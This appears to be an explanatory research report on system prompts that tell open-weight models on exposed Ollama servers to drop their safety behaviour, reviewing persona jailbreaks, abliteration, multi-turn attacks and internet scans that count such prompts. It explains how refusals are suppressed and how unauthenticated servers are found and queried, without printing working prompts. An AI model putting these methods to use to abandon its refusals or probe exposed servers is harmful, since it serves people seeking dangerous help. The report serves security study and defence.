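# Uncensored System Prompts in Open-Weight Model Deployments: Prevalence, Intent and Safeguards

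## Open-weight models, system prompts and refusals

*Silent Brothers*, a 2026 SentinelLABS report on an internet scan by two security firms, found at least 201 publicly reachable servers running language models with standardised instructions to drop their safety behaviour.

Those servers ran open-weight models. A language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how likely each next token is. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run the model. People usually get one from a registry, a public download site such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis,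 2026) attributes the move towards self-hosted models to lower running costs, privacy and control.

A model's operator is the person or organisation that runs it on a server and sets its configuration. When the operator is also the developer, as with most closed models, it can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse and close accounts. SentinelLABS points out that these controls largely disappear once weights circulate as files, because anyone can copy them, retrain them or build them into software the developer will never see. Unless the new operator adds filters, the model's response to a dangerous request then depends on its training and the text it receives.

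### How safety training produces refusals

After its first round of training, on very large amounts of text, a model only continues documents. Given a question about making a poison, it might answer, list more questions, or continue as a crime novel, since all are plausible continuations. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training. They typically start with example conversations, including some in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more likely. Then they generate several replies to the same request, have people or another model judge them, and adjust the weights again to favor the preferred ones. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is often a refusal.

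Refusal is a learned tendency, and the weights contain nothing like a list of banned requests. The model computes probabilities for the next token from everything in its input. Safety training has made the opening words of a refusal very probable after certain kinds of request, but other text in the input can shift those probabilities.

Developers also train models to follow the operator's instructions, since a customer-service assistant that ignored them would be useless. An instruction to stop refusing therefore brings this training into conflict with the training to refuse. Experiments have shown that whether a model still refuses depends on the model and the wording of the instruction.

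### The system prompt and the chat template

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. A bank might use one to limit its assistant to questions about accounts. Software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the newest message into a single sequence of tokens, which the model continues.

A chat template is the pattern for joining the system prompt and messages into the text the model reads. It uses markers to show whose turn it is, and the model learned what they mean in training. Ollama's *Template* page gives an example for Meta's Llama 3.2. If there is a system prompt, the software places it between markers that open and close a system turn. It does the same for each message, labelled by role. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there.

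Other models use other layouts. The same page's template for Mistral v0.3 puts the system prompt inside the user's latest turn, directly before the message. If someone imports a model into Ollama without a template, the model by default receives the user's text verbatim, without the markers that a chat model needs.

Reports on exposed servers use the word "template" loosely. SentinelLABS writes of "uncensored" prompt templates, apparently meaning stock system prompts that appear on many servers. In Ollama, a template is the chat format, with a slot for the system prompt. The two can overlap, because an operator could write a standing instruction directly into the chat template. That instruction might still have no effect. Ollama's *Show model details* page notes that a built-in renderer formats the conversation for some models, so any template packaged with them is not used.

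### Where a system prompt can live

An operator can store a system prompt in the model's package. In Ollama, free and widely used software for running open-weight models on one's own machine, a short text file called a Modelfile defines that package. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gives an example in which one line names Llama 3.2 as the base model. Two more lines set the temperature (how varied the output is) and the length of text the model can take into account. A line beginning with SYSTEM contains the system prompt, which gives the model the role of Mario, the video-game character, acting as an assistant. The operator runs one command to create a named model from the file and another to start it.

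None of this involves training. The Mario model uses the same weights as plain Llama 3.2 and adds a one-sentence system prompt. Adding a sentence about ignoring safety rules would take no more skill. Besides the SYSTEM line, the Modelfile accepts a stored message history, which may include a system message or sample questions and answers that steer the model towards similar replies.

A program can also send a system prompt in the request itself. Ollama's current API specification, which describes how other programs talk to the software, allows this either alongside a single question or as a message with the role "system" in a chat. According to Ollama's code reference, a system prompt sent with a single question overrides the stored one. A program can also ask for raw mode, in which Ollama applies no template and so does not insert the stored prompt.

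A stored system prompt is a default. It stays on the server between conversations, where someone may later find it, but any given request may have supplied a different prompt. A prompt sent with a request is normally part of the application that sends it and is not recorded in the model's package. The sender may not be the operator, since anyone who can reach the server can send their own system prompt.

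### How an Ollama server becomes public

By default, only the machine running Ollama can reach it. Ollama's *FAQ* states that the software listens on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. An operator who wants to use the model from another device can change this with the OLLAMA_HOST setting. The value 0.0.0.0 makes the software listen on all of the machine's network connections. If no router or firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then reach the model's interface, and the machine has become an exposed host.

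SentinelLABS attributes exposure to this single change, which is right for a plain installation, but servers can be exposed in other ways. The FAQ explains how to reach Ollama through a proxy server or tunnelling services such as ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. Many people also run Ollama in Docker, a system that packages software in isolated containers, and the standard command on Ollama's *Docker* page publishes port 11434 from the container. Elestio's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Wide Open Right Now*, a hosting company's blog post, warns that publishing the port this way opens it on all of the machine's addresses and that Docker bypasses the rules of a common Linux firewall. An operator can therefore expose a server without changing OLLAMA_HOST, while believing that the firewall blocks the port.

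Ordinary set-ups use the open setting too. Unraid's *ollama* package, made for home servers, listens on every address unless the user changes it. NCI Frederick's *Using Ollama as an LLM endpoint on FRCE*, a guide for users of a US cancer-research computing cluster, uses the same setting in its example script. Neither set-up by itself puts a model on the public internet or indicates what the model is for.

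Ollama's current authentication page says that the local interface requires no authentication, so anyone who can reach the port can use it. Sign-in and keys apply to the company's online services. Elzer and colleagues note that the lack of authentication is listed as CVE-2025-63389 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Users have asked for a built-in password or key in Ollama since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, a 2026 post by a firm that scans for exposed systems. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for one. Ollama's founder declined it and suggested putting a proxy in front of the software. He said that authentication set-ups vary and that established proxy servers already handle them. LeakIX calls the decision negligence. It argues that most people who run Ollama are developers, researchers or hobbyists who will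 never configure a proxy, and adds that the makers of the databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch changed their defaults after attackers exploited thousands of open installations.

LeakIX found 12,269 Ollama servers with no authentication. A large number of operators therefore leave their servers open, and these are the servers that matter for studying system prompts. LeakIX also takes the count as proof that "nobody" follows the advice to use a proxy, but a server behind a well-configured proxy would not have been counted.

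### What an exposed host returns

Elzer and colleagues report that Ollama's interface lets a visitor list the available models, see which are running, request the details of any model, and query it. Visitors can also download, copy, delete and create models. The current specification lets a creation request embed a system prompt in the new model, so on an unprotected server, someone other than the operator may have written a stored prompt.

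A scanner reads stored prompts by requesting the list of models and then the details of each. According to Ollama's code reference, the reply to the second request has separate fields for the system prompt and the whole Modelfile. A visible prompt is a system prompt that an exposed host returns to an outside query in this way, and SentinelLABS counted only visible prompts.

Ollama's current documentation is less clear on this step. The API specification and the page on model details both describe the reply, but neither mentions a system prompt or a Modelfile in it. The code reference is older. pkg.go.dev (2026), a documentation site for the programming language Go, dates version 0.16.3 of a companion package to 17 February, while Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) list version 0.40.17 on 21 November. Ollama may have removed the fields between those dates, but it seems more likely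 that the documentation is incomplete. The current Modelfile reference still tells users to print a model's Modelfile with the "show" command, and the code reference says that Ollama's command-line program uses the same interface.

Researchers also use this interface in honeypots, decoy servers that record what strangers do to them. Scans, by contrast, record how operators configure their servers. Elzer and colleagues built a honeypot that imitates Ollama's replies without running a language model. Since a decoy has no legitimate users, any contact with it is suspect.

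### Guard-off prompts and uncensored models

A guard-off prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety behaviour. It changes the model's input but not its weights. An uncensored model has weights that were trained from the start, or changed later, so that it seldom refuses. One way to make such a model is to train an existing one further on conversations that contain no refusals. Another is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear when the model is about to refuse. Elzer and colleagues describe abliterated models as losing the refusals but keeping their core capabilities.

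The system prompt and the weights can be altered independently, which gives four combinations. The examples below all start from Llama 3.2, and "altered" means changed to reduce refusals.

| | Weights intact | Weights altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompt** | Llama 3.2 with Ollama's Mario prompt. It plays the character and keeps its trained refusals. | An abliterated copy of Llama 3.2 with the same Mario prompt. It seldom refuses, and nothing in the prompt reveals this. |
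| **Guard-off prompt** | Unmodified Llama 3.2 with a stored prompt that declares its safety rules void. The trained refusals are still in the weights and may or may not hold. | An abliterated copy of Llama 3.2 with that same guard-off prompt. It seldom refuses, and the prompt may add little. |

An operator can remove a guard-off prompt by deleting a line, and a user can replace it by sending another prompt. Neither step restores refusals in an uncensored model, because the model's own refusal behavior no longer works. A search for guard-off wording will also miss an uncensored model that runs with a bland prompt or none.

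SentinelLABS's 201 hosts belong in the bottom row of the table, but its report does not specify which column. The report's statement that the prompts "explicitly remove safety guardrails" describes their wording, not their effect on the models. Some of the models may have kept refusing requests, and others may have had few refusals left to remove.

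## Experiments on what a guard-off system prompt changes

SentinelLABS identified guard-off prompts by their wording, so its count measures harm only if the prompts work. Testing that requires an experiment in which researchers give a model a system prompt without changing its weights, send it harmful requests and grade the replies. Several groups ran similar experiments in 2025 and 2026, though none used the stock prompts from exposed hosts. In their results, the same prompt can remove most of one model's refusals but few of another's, and harmful output rises much less than refusals fall.

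### Prompts built to lower refusals

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, ran the closest test. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer what it would normally refuse, and a persona prompt describes a character for the model to play. Their program started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films. Over 40 rounds, it used a language model to merge and reword the descriptions, and kept those that led to the fewest refusals from the target model. The targets were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, two closed OpenAI models. They then tried the winning personas, unchanged, on three open-weight models. This is similar to an operator copying someone else's guard-off prompt, since nobody tuned the text to that operator's model.

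Each model received 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and 1,200 from TrustLLM, a benchmark whose requests are already written as jailbreaks. A classifier marked refusals, and GPT-4o-mini separately judged whether each reply contained harmful content.

| Model | Test set | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, with persona | Harmful replies, no persona | Harmful replies, with persona |
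|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.6% | 24.6% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TrustLLM | 87.6% | 37.1% | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.6% | 87.5% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TrustLLM | 93.4% | 74.7% | 24.0% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AdvBench | 98.7% | 62.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | TrustLLM | 84.4% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 35.7% |

The same persona reduced refusals on AdvBench by three quarters in Qwen but by only an eighth in Llama. (DeepSeek-V3 received a different persona, so its results are not strictly comparable.) Even in Qwen, fewer than one in ten AdvBench replies was harmful. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes deflected, neither openly refusing nor supplying what was requested. An operator who checked only for open refusals would therefore overestimate the prompt's effect.

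Zhang and colleagues also combined the personas with PAP, a method that rewrites a request so that its harmful intent looks innocuous. On AdvBench, PAP alone drew harmful replies from Llama 49.3% of the time. Adding the persona raised this to 80.5%, although the persona by itself had hardly affected that model. Qwen's rate rose from 59.8% to 80.4%. A guard-off prompt may therefore help people who already know how to disguise a harmful request more than people who ask bluntly.

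These personas differ from the stock instructions in the SentinelLABS scan. An automated search against a refusal classifier probably finds stronger text than most operators would write, so the measured effect on refusals may be near the upper end of what a hand-written prompt achieves. But a plain command could work through a different mechanism, and the experiment did not test plain commands. The models date from 2024, and a small model that had also been a target judged harmfulness.

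### Ordinary system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested milder wording on newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that prioritized refusing unsafe requests, answering directly where that was safe, or asking clarifying questions. Each kind had vague and more explicit versions. Ten open-weight models answered the same 850 safe and unsafe requests under every prompt, and three closed models answered about 30 each.

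A refusal rate can fall because a model has become worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or because it has become less willing to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception and memory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

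d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones when it refuses, while a higher c means it refuses fewer requests of both kinds.

The system prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.302 under the prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 under those that put answering first. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. With a d′ of 2.4, about the average in the experiment, a model with these average values of c would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the refusal-first prompts, and 74% and 4% under the answer-first prompts.

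Eight percentage points is a modest change, but the answer-first prompts never asked the model to answer unsafe requests. A guard-off prompt pushes much harder in the same direction. If it also works mainly on c, the model should still respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, with refusals persisting longest for the most harmful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test this, and they caution that d′ describes how a model refuses and does not directly measure whether it recognises harm. Their grader, Llama 3.1 8B, was also weak. It was one of the models under test, and a human rater agreed with the final automated labels on only 72 of 105 replies. Most of the disagreements concerned a category for partial, safe help, so the counts of outright refusals are probably more accurate than that figure suggests.

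System prompts had much larger effects on some models in biology. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein-design tasks, some involving toxins or dangerous pathogens. In a side test, they tried four alternative system prompts on five of the models, using 36 of the requests. Refusal rates varied across prompts by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro.

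Weidener and colleagues doubt that Anthropic trains refusals more firmly into its weights. Nearly all of the Anthropic refusals carried the same reason code, and they read this as a sign that a layer around the model, which was reached through the company's own interface, produced a few standard refusals. Downloaded weights do not include such a layer. If the researchers are right, the stability of a closed service is a poor guide to how an open-weight model behaves under a hostile operator.

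*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes tests of Llama 3.3 70B on court work that the model tended to refuse or hedge. A single sentence identifying the court halved the refusal rate. A longer prompt, with a task description and a clause authorising sensitive content, mainly removed disclaimers and reduced refusals only moderately. In a guard-off prompt, a believable context may therefore do more than a declaration that no rules apply, but the court's requests were legitimate and the researchers ran each system prompt only once.

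System prompts also have uneven effects when used to add refusals. *XSTest*, a 2024 benchmark, showed that safety prompts can increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. But *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited and inconsistent gains from safety prompts in models that also read images. One, Qwen3-VL, refused 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test set when given a safety prompt.

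### Why the same prompt affects models differently

Developers use different training examples and different amounts of safety training, so the tendency to refuse is stronger in some models than in others. The same guard-off prompt can therefore stop one model from refusing while another still refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth's data fit this account. The choice of model had a larger effect on willingness to refuse than the kind of system prompt did (partial eta squared of 0.94 versus 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1).

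In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) looked for the mechanism inside two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often associate a trait with a direction in the space of those numbers. Zhong and Li gave the models system prompts that called for a compliant character or its opposite, and took the average difference in activations as a "compliant persona" direction. They then added that direction to the activations while the models read 313 harmful requests.

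The persona cut Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. When Zhong and Li removed the persona component at a late layer, Llama's rate rose back to 96.8%. Removing a random direction instead left it at 1.6%. Adding a refusal direction to counter the persona failed at an early layer and partly worked at late layers. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes a refusal but the persona blocks its expression.

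This gives a plausible account of how a guard-off prompt could suppress refusals that remain intact in the weights. But Zhong and Li changed the activations directly, and their experiment doesn't show that typed instructions shift them as far. Steering also damaged the output. Of Llama's steered replies, 56.2% were incoherent or leaked only part of an answer, and 42.2% counted as real compliance.

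The relationship between the persona and refusal directions may also vary across models. Zhong and Li found the two weakly opposed in both of the standard transformers they tested. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also separates a persona component from refusal in role-play attacks, but reports that the two are aligned in transformers and opposed in models of other designs. In one of its tests, strengthening refusal alone roughly halved the success rate of a role-play attack, to 30.0%. Many replies opened with a refusal, but some then returned to character and complied.

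The effect of a guard-off prompt also depends on whether the developer has trained the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained on examples of conflicting messages to follow the system message over the developer's message, and the developer's over the user's. This protects an operator from users who try to override its rules, but it doesn't protect against the operator, who writes the top-ranked system message. Whether gpt-oss drops its refusals when the system message tells it to therefore depends on how firmly its other training instilled them.

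Studies of how well models obey system prompts tend to use protective prompts. *HIPO* (2026) introduces a training method for improving this obedience and tests it with a system prompt that requires the model to refuse harmful requests but allows harmless educational answers. The trained model wrongly refused 8.6% of harmless queries, compared with 28.1% after standard fine-tuning. A model that follows a careful operator this closely might follow a careless one just as closely, unless its developer trains it to maintain some refusals regardless of the system prompt.

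### Refusals under pressure from users

How much a guard-off prompt adds also depends on what users can get without one. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study (Chang, Conley et al., 2025), reports attacks on eight open-weight models through user messages. With 1,024 single messages per model, success rates ranged from 6.35% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 21.97% for Mistral Large 2. When the attacking program could continue the conversation, they ranged from 25.86% for Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2. The averages were 13% for single messages and 64% for conversations.

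Some conversations escalated from harmless questions. Others split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts or asked the model to play a role. Role-play worked 92.44% of the time on Mistral Large 2 and 19.80% on Gemma 3 1B. Chang and colleagues infer from published documents that the gaps between models reflect their developers' priorities, and note that Meta expects those who deploy Llama to add their own protections. Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest model in the group, which could partly explain its low rate.

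These figures need some care because Cisco sells the product that ran the tests, a language model judged success, and the definition of failure includes revealing confidential information as well as producing harmful content. Even so, the conversation results suggest that a patient user can already get past the refusals of Mistral Large 2 or Llama 3.3 70B (87.02%) most of the time. On those models, a guard-off prompt would mainly save effort. It could make more difference on gpt-oss-20b, where the same conversations worked 39.66% of the time, and for users who give up after one request.

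The purpose a user states in a single message can change how often models comply. In a 2026 pilot, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single message asking for help with terrorist activity. The testers kept the technical content the same and changed the stated purpose. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful aim and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

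That research claim was in the user's message, not the system prompt, so the pilot did not test a guard-off prompt. But it shows how much a change of context affects refusals in models that still have their safety training. The court experiment suggests a similar effect when the operator supplies the context.

### What changes when someone alters the weights

Uncensored models, of which 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals on Hugging Face, provide a useful comparison.

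To abliterate a model, someone compares the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce, treats the average difference as an estimate of the refusal direction, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer express much of that direction. The model still receives the same harmful requests, but the internal signal that used to lead to a refusal is weak or missing.

Abliteration does not always remove every refusal. Zhong and Li cite later work in which refusal occupies several dimensions, so suppressing one estimated direction can leave some of it in place. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that abliteration generally reduced refusals of harmful requests, but that more survived in models whose developers had combined several safety measures during pretraining, such as filtering the data and including examples of refusals. *Is Abliteration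 Getting Harder?* (2026) compared newer models from four families with their predecessors. Abliteration left significantly more refusals in the newer model in eight of 16 statistical tests, and fewer in four.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested models that people distribute, 20 modified and five unmodified, on 50 unsafe prompts. Almost all the prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The preprint had reported 74.1% and 18.8%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost none to more than 75%. Compliance with requests for biased content rose least.

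Sokhansanj counted both partial and full answers as compliance, and nonsense as non-compliance. GPT-5 graded the replies and agreed with his own labels on whether a reply complied in 99.7% of 300 sampled cases. The comparison group is weaker, because it had only five unmodified models and did not include the originals of all 20 modified ones. One of the five, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the others complied with 18% or fewer. The difference between the two groups' averages is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but it does not measure the effect of modifying any particular model.

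The Tech Against Terrorism pilot included two uncensored builds from public repositories, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, but their compliance was well above that in Zhang and colleagues' results, where even Qwen still refused a quarter of AdvBench requests when given a persona designed to stop refusals. The experiments used different requests and graders, so the sizes of the effects cannot be compared exactly.

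Altering weights can have drawbacks that changing a prompt does not. Sokhansanj writes that uncensored models keep comparable performance on harmless tasks, but his tests used only unsafe prompts. In those tests, 2.6% of the modified models' replies were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examined subtler changes by giving two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, a financial decision task. The original models made 10,800 decisions without refusing once, so any difference after abliteration was a side effect. The abliterated Gemma expressed less confidence in its decisions, and the abliterated Qwen expressed more. Poorer instruction-following did not explain the changes. An operator who abliterates a model only to reduce refusals may also change how it behaves on tasks it never refused.

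### Compliance and useful help

A model can stop refusing without giving much help. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, one classifier rated 75.1% of the replies that were not refusals as harmful, which left 16.8% of all replies after abliteration neither refusals nor harmful. Another classifier rated only 55.8% of the same non-refusals as harmful, so how dangerous an uncensored model appears depends heavily on the choice of classifier.

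Graders can also mistake unsafe replies for safe ones. Tech Against Terrorism counted 57% of replies as full refusals, but another 15% contained a warning about the danger followed by the requested content. A grader that looks only for the opening words of a refusal would record those replies as safe.

Judging whether harmful instructions would actually work is difficult and sometimes dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past those refusals and marked the answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. A jailbroken model could therefore comply fully and still be wrong far more often than the same model answering normally. If guard-off prompts reduce accuracy in a similar way, a drop in refusals overstates how much useful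 help they unlock.

That loss of capability seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The strongest model, Opus 4.6, lost very little accuracy under nearly all the jailbreaks when it had the most time to reason. Accuracy still tended to drop on tasks that demanded more reasoning. All five models are closed, but the researchers expect the trend to hold in other families. If it does, an operator who loads a stronger model under an old guard-off prompt may get better harmful answers even if the refusal rate stays the same.

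## Internet scans that count guard-off prompts

Researchers wrote or generated the prompts in those experiments. To find out which prompts operators have installed, security firms scan the internet for exposed hosts and read their configurations. In results published in January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems, found standardised guard-off prompts on about 0.11% of hosts. Reuters reported a figure of 7.5% from the same research, but that figure measures something else.

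### From a server's address to a labelled prompt

A count like this takes six steps: find the hosts, list their models, request each model's configuration, extract the system prompt, group near-identical texts, and decide which groups are guard-off prompts. SentinelLABS describes its procedure only briefly, but Ollama's documentation and other scans show how the steps can work.

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found hosts through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They searched for Ollama's usual port, 11434, and for the phrase "Ollama is running", which the software returns to visitors. They tested the queries on servers they already knew and checked some of the results by hand. In *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys scanned all 65,535 ports and found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than 11434,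 so a search limited to that port misses many hosts.

Some apparent hosts are decoys. Censys first found about 21,100 hosts, more than half of them in a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts in that network offered at least 49 services, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26. Few real users would run so many services on one machine, so Censys suspected honeypots. It dropped every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. SentinelLABS does not mention such a filter.

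After finding the hosts, Hou and colleagues probed only a sample of each type of service, large enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. For a large population, that takes about 384 servers. A sample of this size can show how common a widespread weakness is, but it is too small to measure something as rare as guard-off prompts. If 0.11% of hosts have one, a random sample of 384 has a 64% chance of containing none, so counting them requires probing nearly every host.

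The next request returns a host's list of models. According to Ollama's code reference, each entry gives the model's name, size, family, date last modified and digest (a short fingerprint computed from the package). Matching digests would suggest that two hosts hold the same package.

Model names are a less reliable guide to what a server runs. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan in which the security firm Rapid7 read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 counted 1,190 servers with the names gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus. Those are closed models, so the entries are probably renamed small models. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud and not on the server.

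The same lists contained signs of outside access on 4,209 servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 of them, Rapid7 found entries that looked like markers left by strangers, some with the server's own address in the name. Another common sign was a model fetched from a bare numerical address. These traces make it risky to assume that the operator installed everything on a server, though they do not show that anyone changed a system prompt.

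The scanner then sends a "show" request for each name on the list to get the model's details. The gap in Ollama's current documentation does not cast doubt on the SentinelLABS study, because the code reference still listed the system prompt as part of the reply after the scan had finished.

The code reference also shows that Ollama omits the field from its reply when the field is empty. A plain Llama model with no stored prompt therefore returns a template and settings but no system prompt. The scanner cannot detect any prompt that an application sends with its requests.

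A scanner can easily extract a prompt that is stored in its own field. Instructions in the stored message history or the chat template appear in other fields of the same reply, so a scanner that reads only the system field will miss them. The scanner gets the exact stored text from any of these fields without running the model.

These scans collect many texts, most of them presumably harmless. To search them for telltale phrases, researchers would have to know the phrases in advance. Grouping similar texts first reveals wording that appears on many hosts, and researchers can then read and label one example from each group.

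### How clustering finds stock wording

People who copy a prompt often change it slightly, for example by adding a sentence, fixing a typo or changing the capitalization. An exact comparison would treat these copies as unrelated. Clustering measures how similar the texts are and groups those that are close enough.

Ollama's documentation contains a harmless example. An older copy of its API page creates a model with the prompt "You are mario from Super Mario Bros." The current Modelfile reference has "You are Mario from super mario bros, acting as an assistant." A simple way to compare the two is to ignore capitals and punctuation, split each text into pairs of neighbouring words, and divide the number of shared pairs by the number of distinct pairs found in either text.

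The short prompt has six pairs, starting with "you are" and "are mario". The longer one contains all six and four more, so the score is 6/10, or 0.60. The table compares the short prompt with the longer one and with three invented alternatives.

| Text compared with the short Mario prompt | Shared pairs | Different pairs in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are Mario from super mario bros, acting as an assistant. | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
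| You are Luigi from Super Mario Bros. | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Eres Mario, de Super Mario Bros., y trabajas como asistente. | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |
| Answer as Nintendo's moustached plumber would. | 0 | 11 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the two Mario prompts from the documentation form a group that excludes the others. The Spanish version means almost the same as the longer prompt, but it shares only the game's title with the short one. The paraphrase in the last row describes the same character but shares no wording with it. An operator who translates a guard-off prompt or writes one in their own words can avoid this kind of search unintentionally.

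The Luigi prompt shows the opposite error. It asks for a different character but scores nearly as high as the true match, and a threshold of 0.50 would include it in the group. With guard-off prompts, such an error could group prompts with opposite meanings, because an instruction to refuse dangerous requests can share most of its words with an instruction never to refuse them, so someone still has to read the groups before labelling them.

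Researchers can also compare texts by meaning, using a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. This should catch more paraphrases and translations, but it would also group more prompts that merely share a subject. Neither method helps much when a prompt's effect isn't apparent from its wording. Zhang and colleagues used character descriptions to reduce refusals, and a person labelling prompts could easily mistake one for ordinary role-play.

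### The SentinelLABS and Censys study

The Hacker News names the study's researchers as Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro and Silas Cutler. Over 293 days, the scan recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Hosts averaged about 41 observations each, but the 13% that appeared more than 100 times, roughly 23,000 machines, account for nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once.

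About 30% of the hosts were in China and 20% in the United States. By type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. In a second classification, by broad type of infrastructure, 32% were with large cloud companies and 32% were on telecom or residential networks. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

The hosts ran a narrow range of models. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the order stayed the same whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or the days each host appeared. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Nearly half of all hosts had a model in the same compressed format, which stores most weights in about four bits each so the model fits on ordinary hardware.

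Zhang and colleagues' persona affected Llama and Qwen models of this size very differently, so the effect of the guard-off prompts in the scan depends partly on which models used them. SentinelLABS does not break the prompts down by model.

More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions from other programs, such as running code or searching a database. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as configured to execute code and reach external systems, and considers exposed hosts of this kind the most serious risk in its data. It also found image input on 22% of hosts and models trained for multi-step reasoning on 26%.

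The tool figure counts hosts that advertise tool calling, and the share with tools actually connected may be much lower. Hosts advertise capabilities in their reply to the "show" request, and Ollama's current page defines that field as a list of supported features. In the older API documentation, the calling program supplies the tools in its chat request. A host can therefore advertise tool calling just because someone downloaded a model that supports it. SentinelLABS does not report how many hosts with guard-off prompts advertised tools, so the data do not show how often the two risks occur together.

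SentinelLABS counted 201 hosts with standardised guard-off templates. This is a lower bound because the scan captured only visible prompts. The Hacker News reports the figure without that qualification, which makes it look like a complete count.

SentinelLABS did not publish the templates or the rule it used to match them, and it does not appear to have released either since. There are good reasons not to print working guard-off prompts, but the matching rule, or even the number of distinct templates and how many hosts shared each one, would reveal much less and would help others interpret the result. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the 201 hosts all had variants of one popular text or belonged to dozens of small groups.

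Without the rule, it is also unclear how the researchers treated a host with several models. The average host had three to four models at a time, and 1.46% of hosts had 20 or more. A host with 20 models was presumably counted even if only one had a guard-off prompt, though it differs a good deal from a host that runs a single model with its safety instructions reversed.

Language could matter even more: if the researchers started from English phrases, they would have missed guard-off prompts in Chinese, and China had the most hosts. Other teams cannot check whether this happened, or apply the same rule to a newer scan to see whether such prompts are becoming more common.

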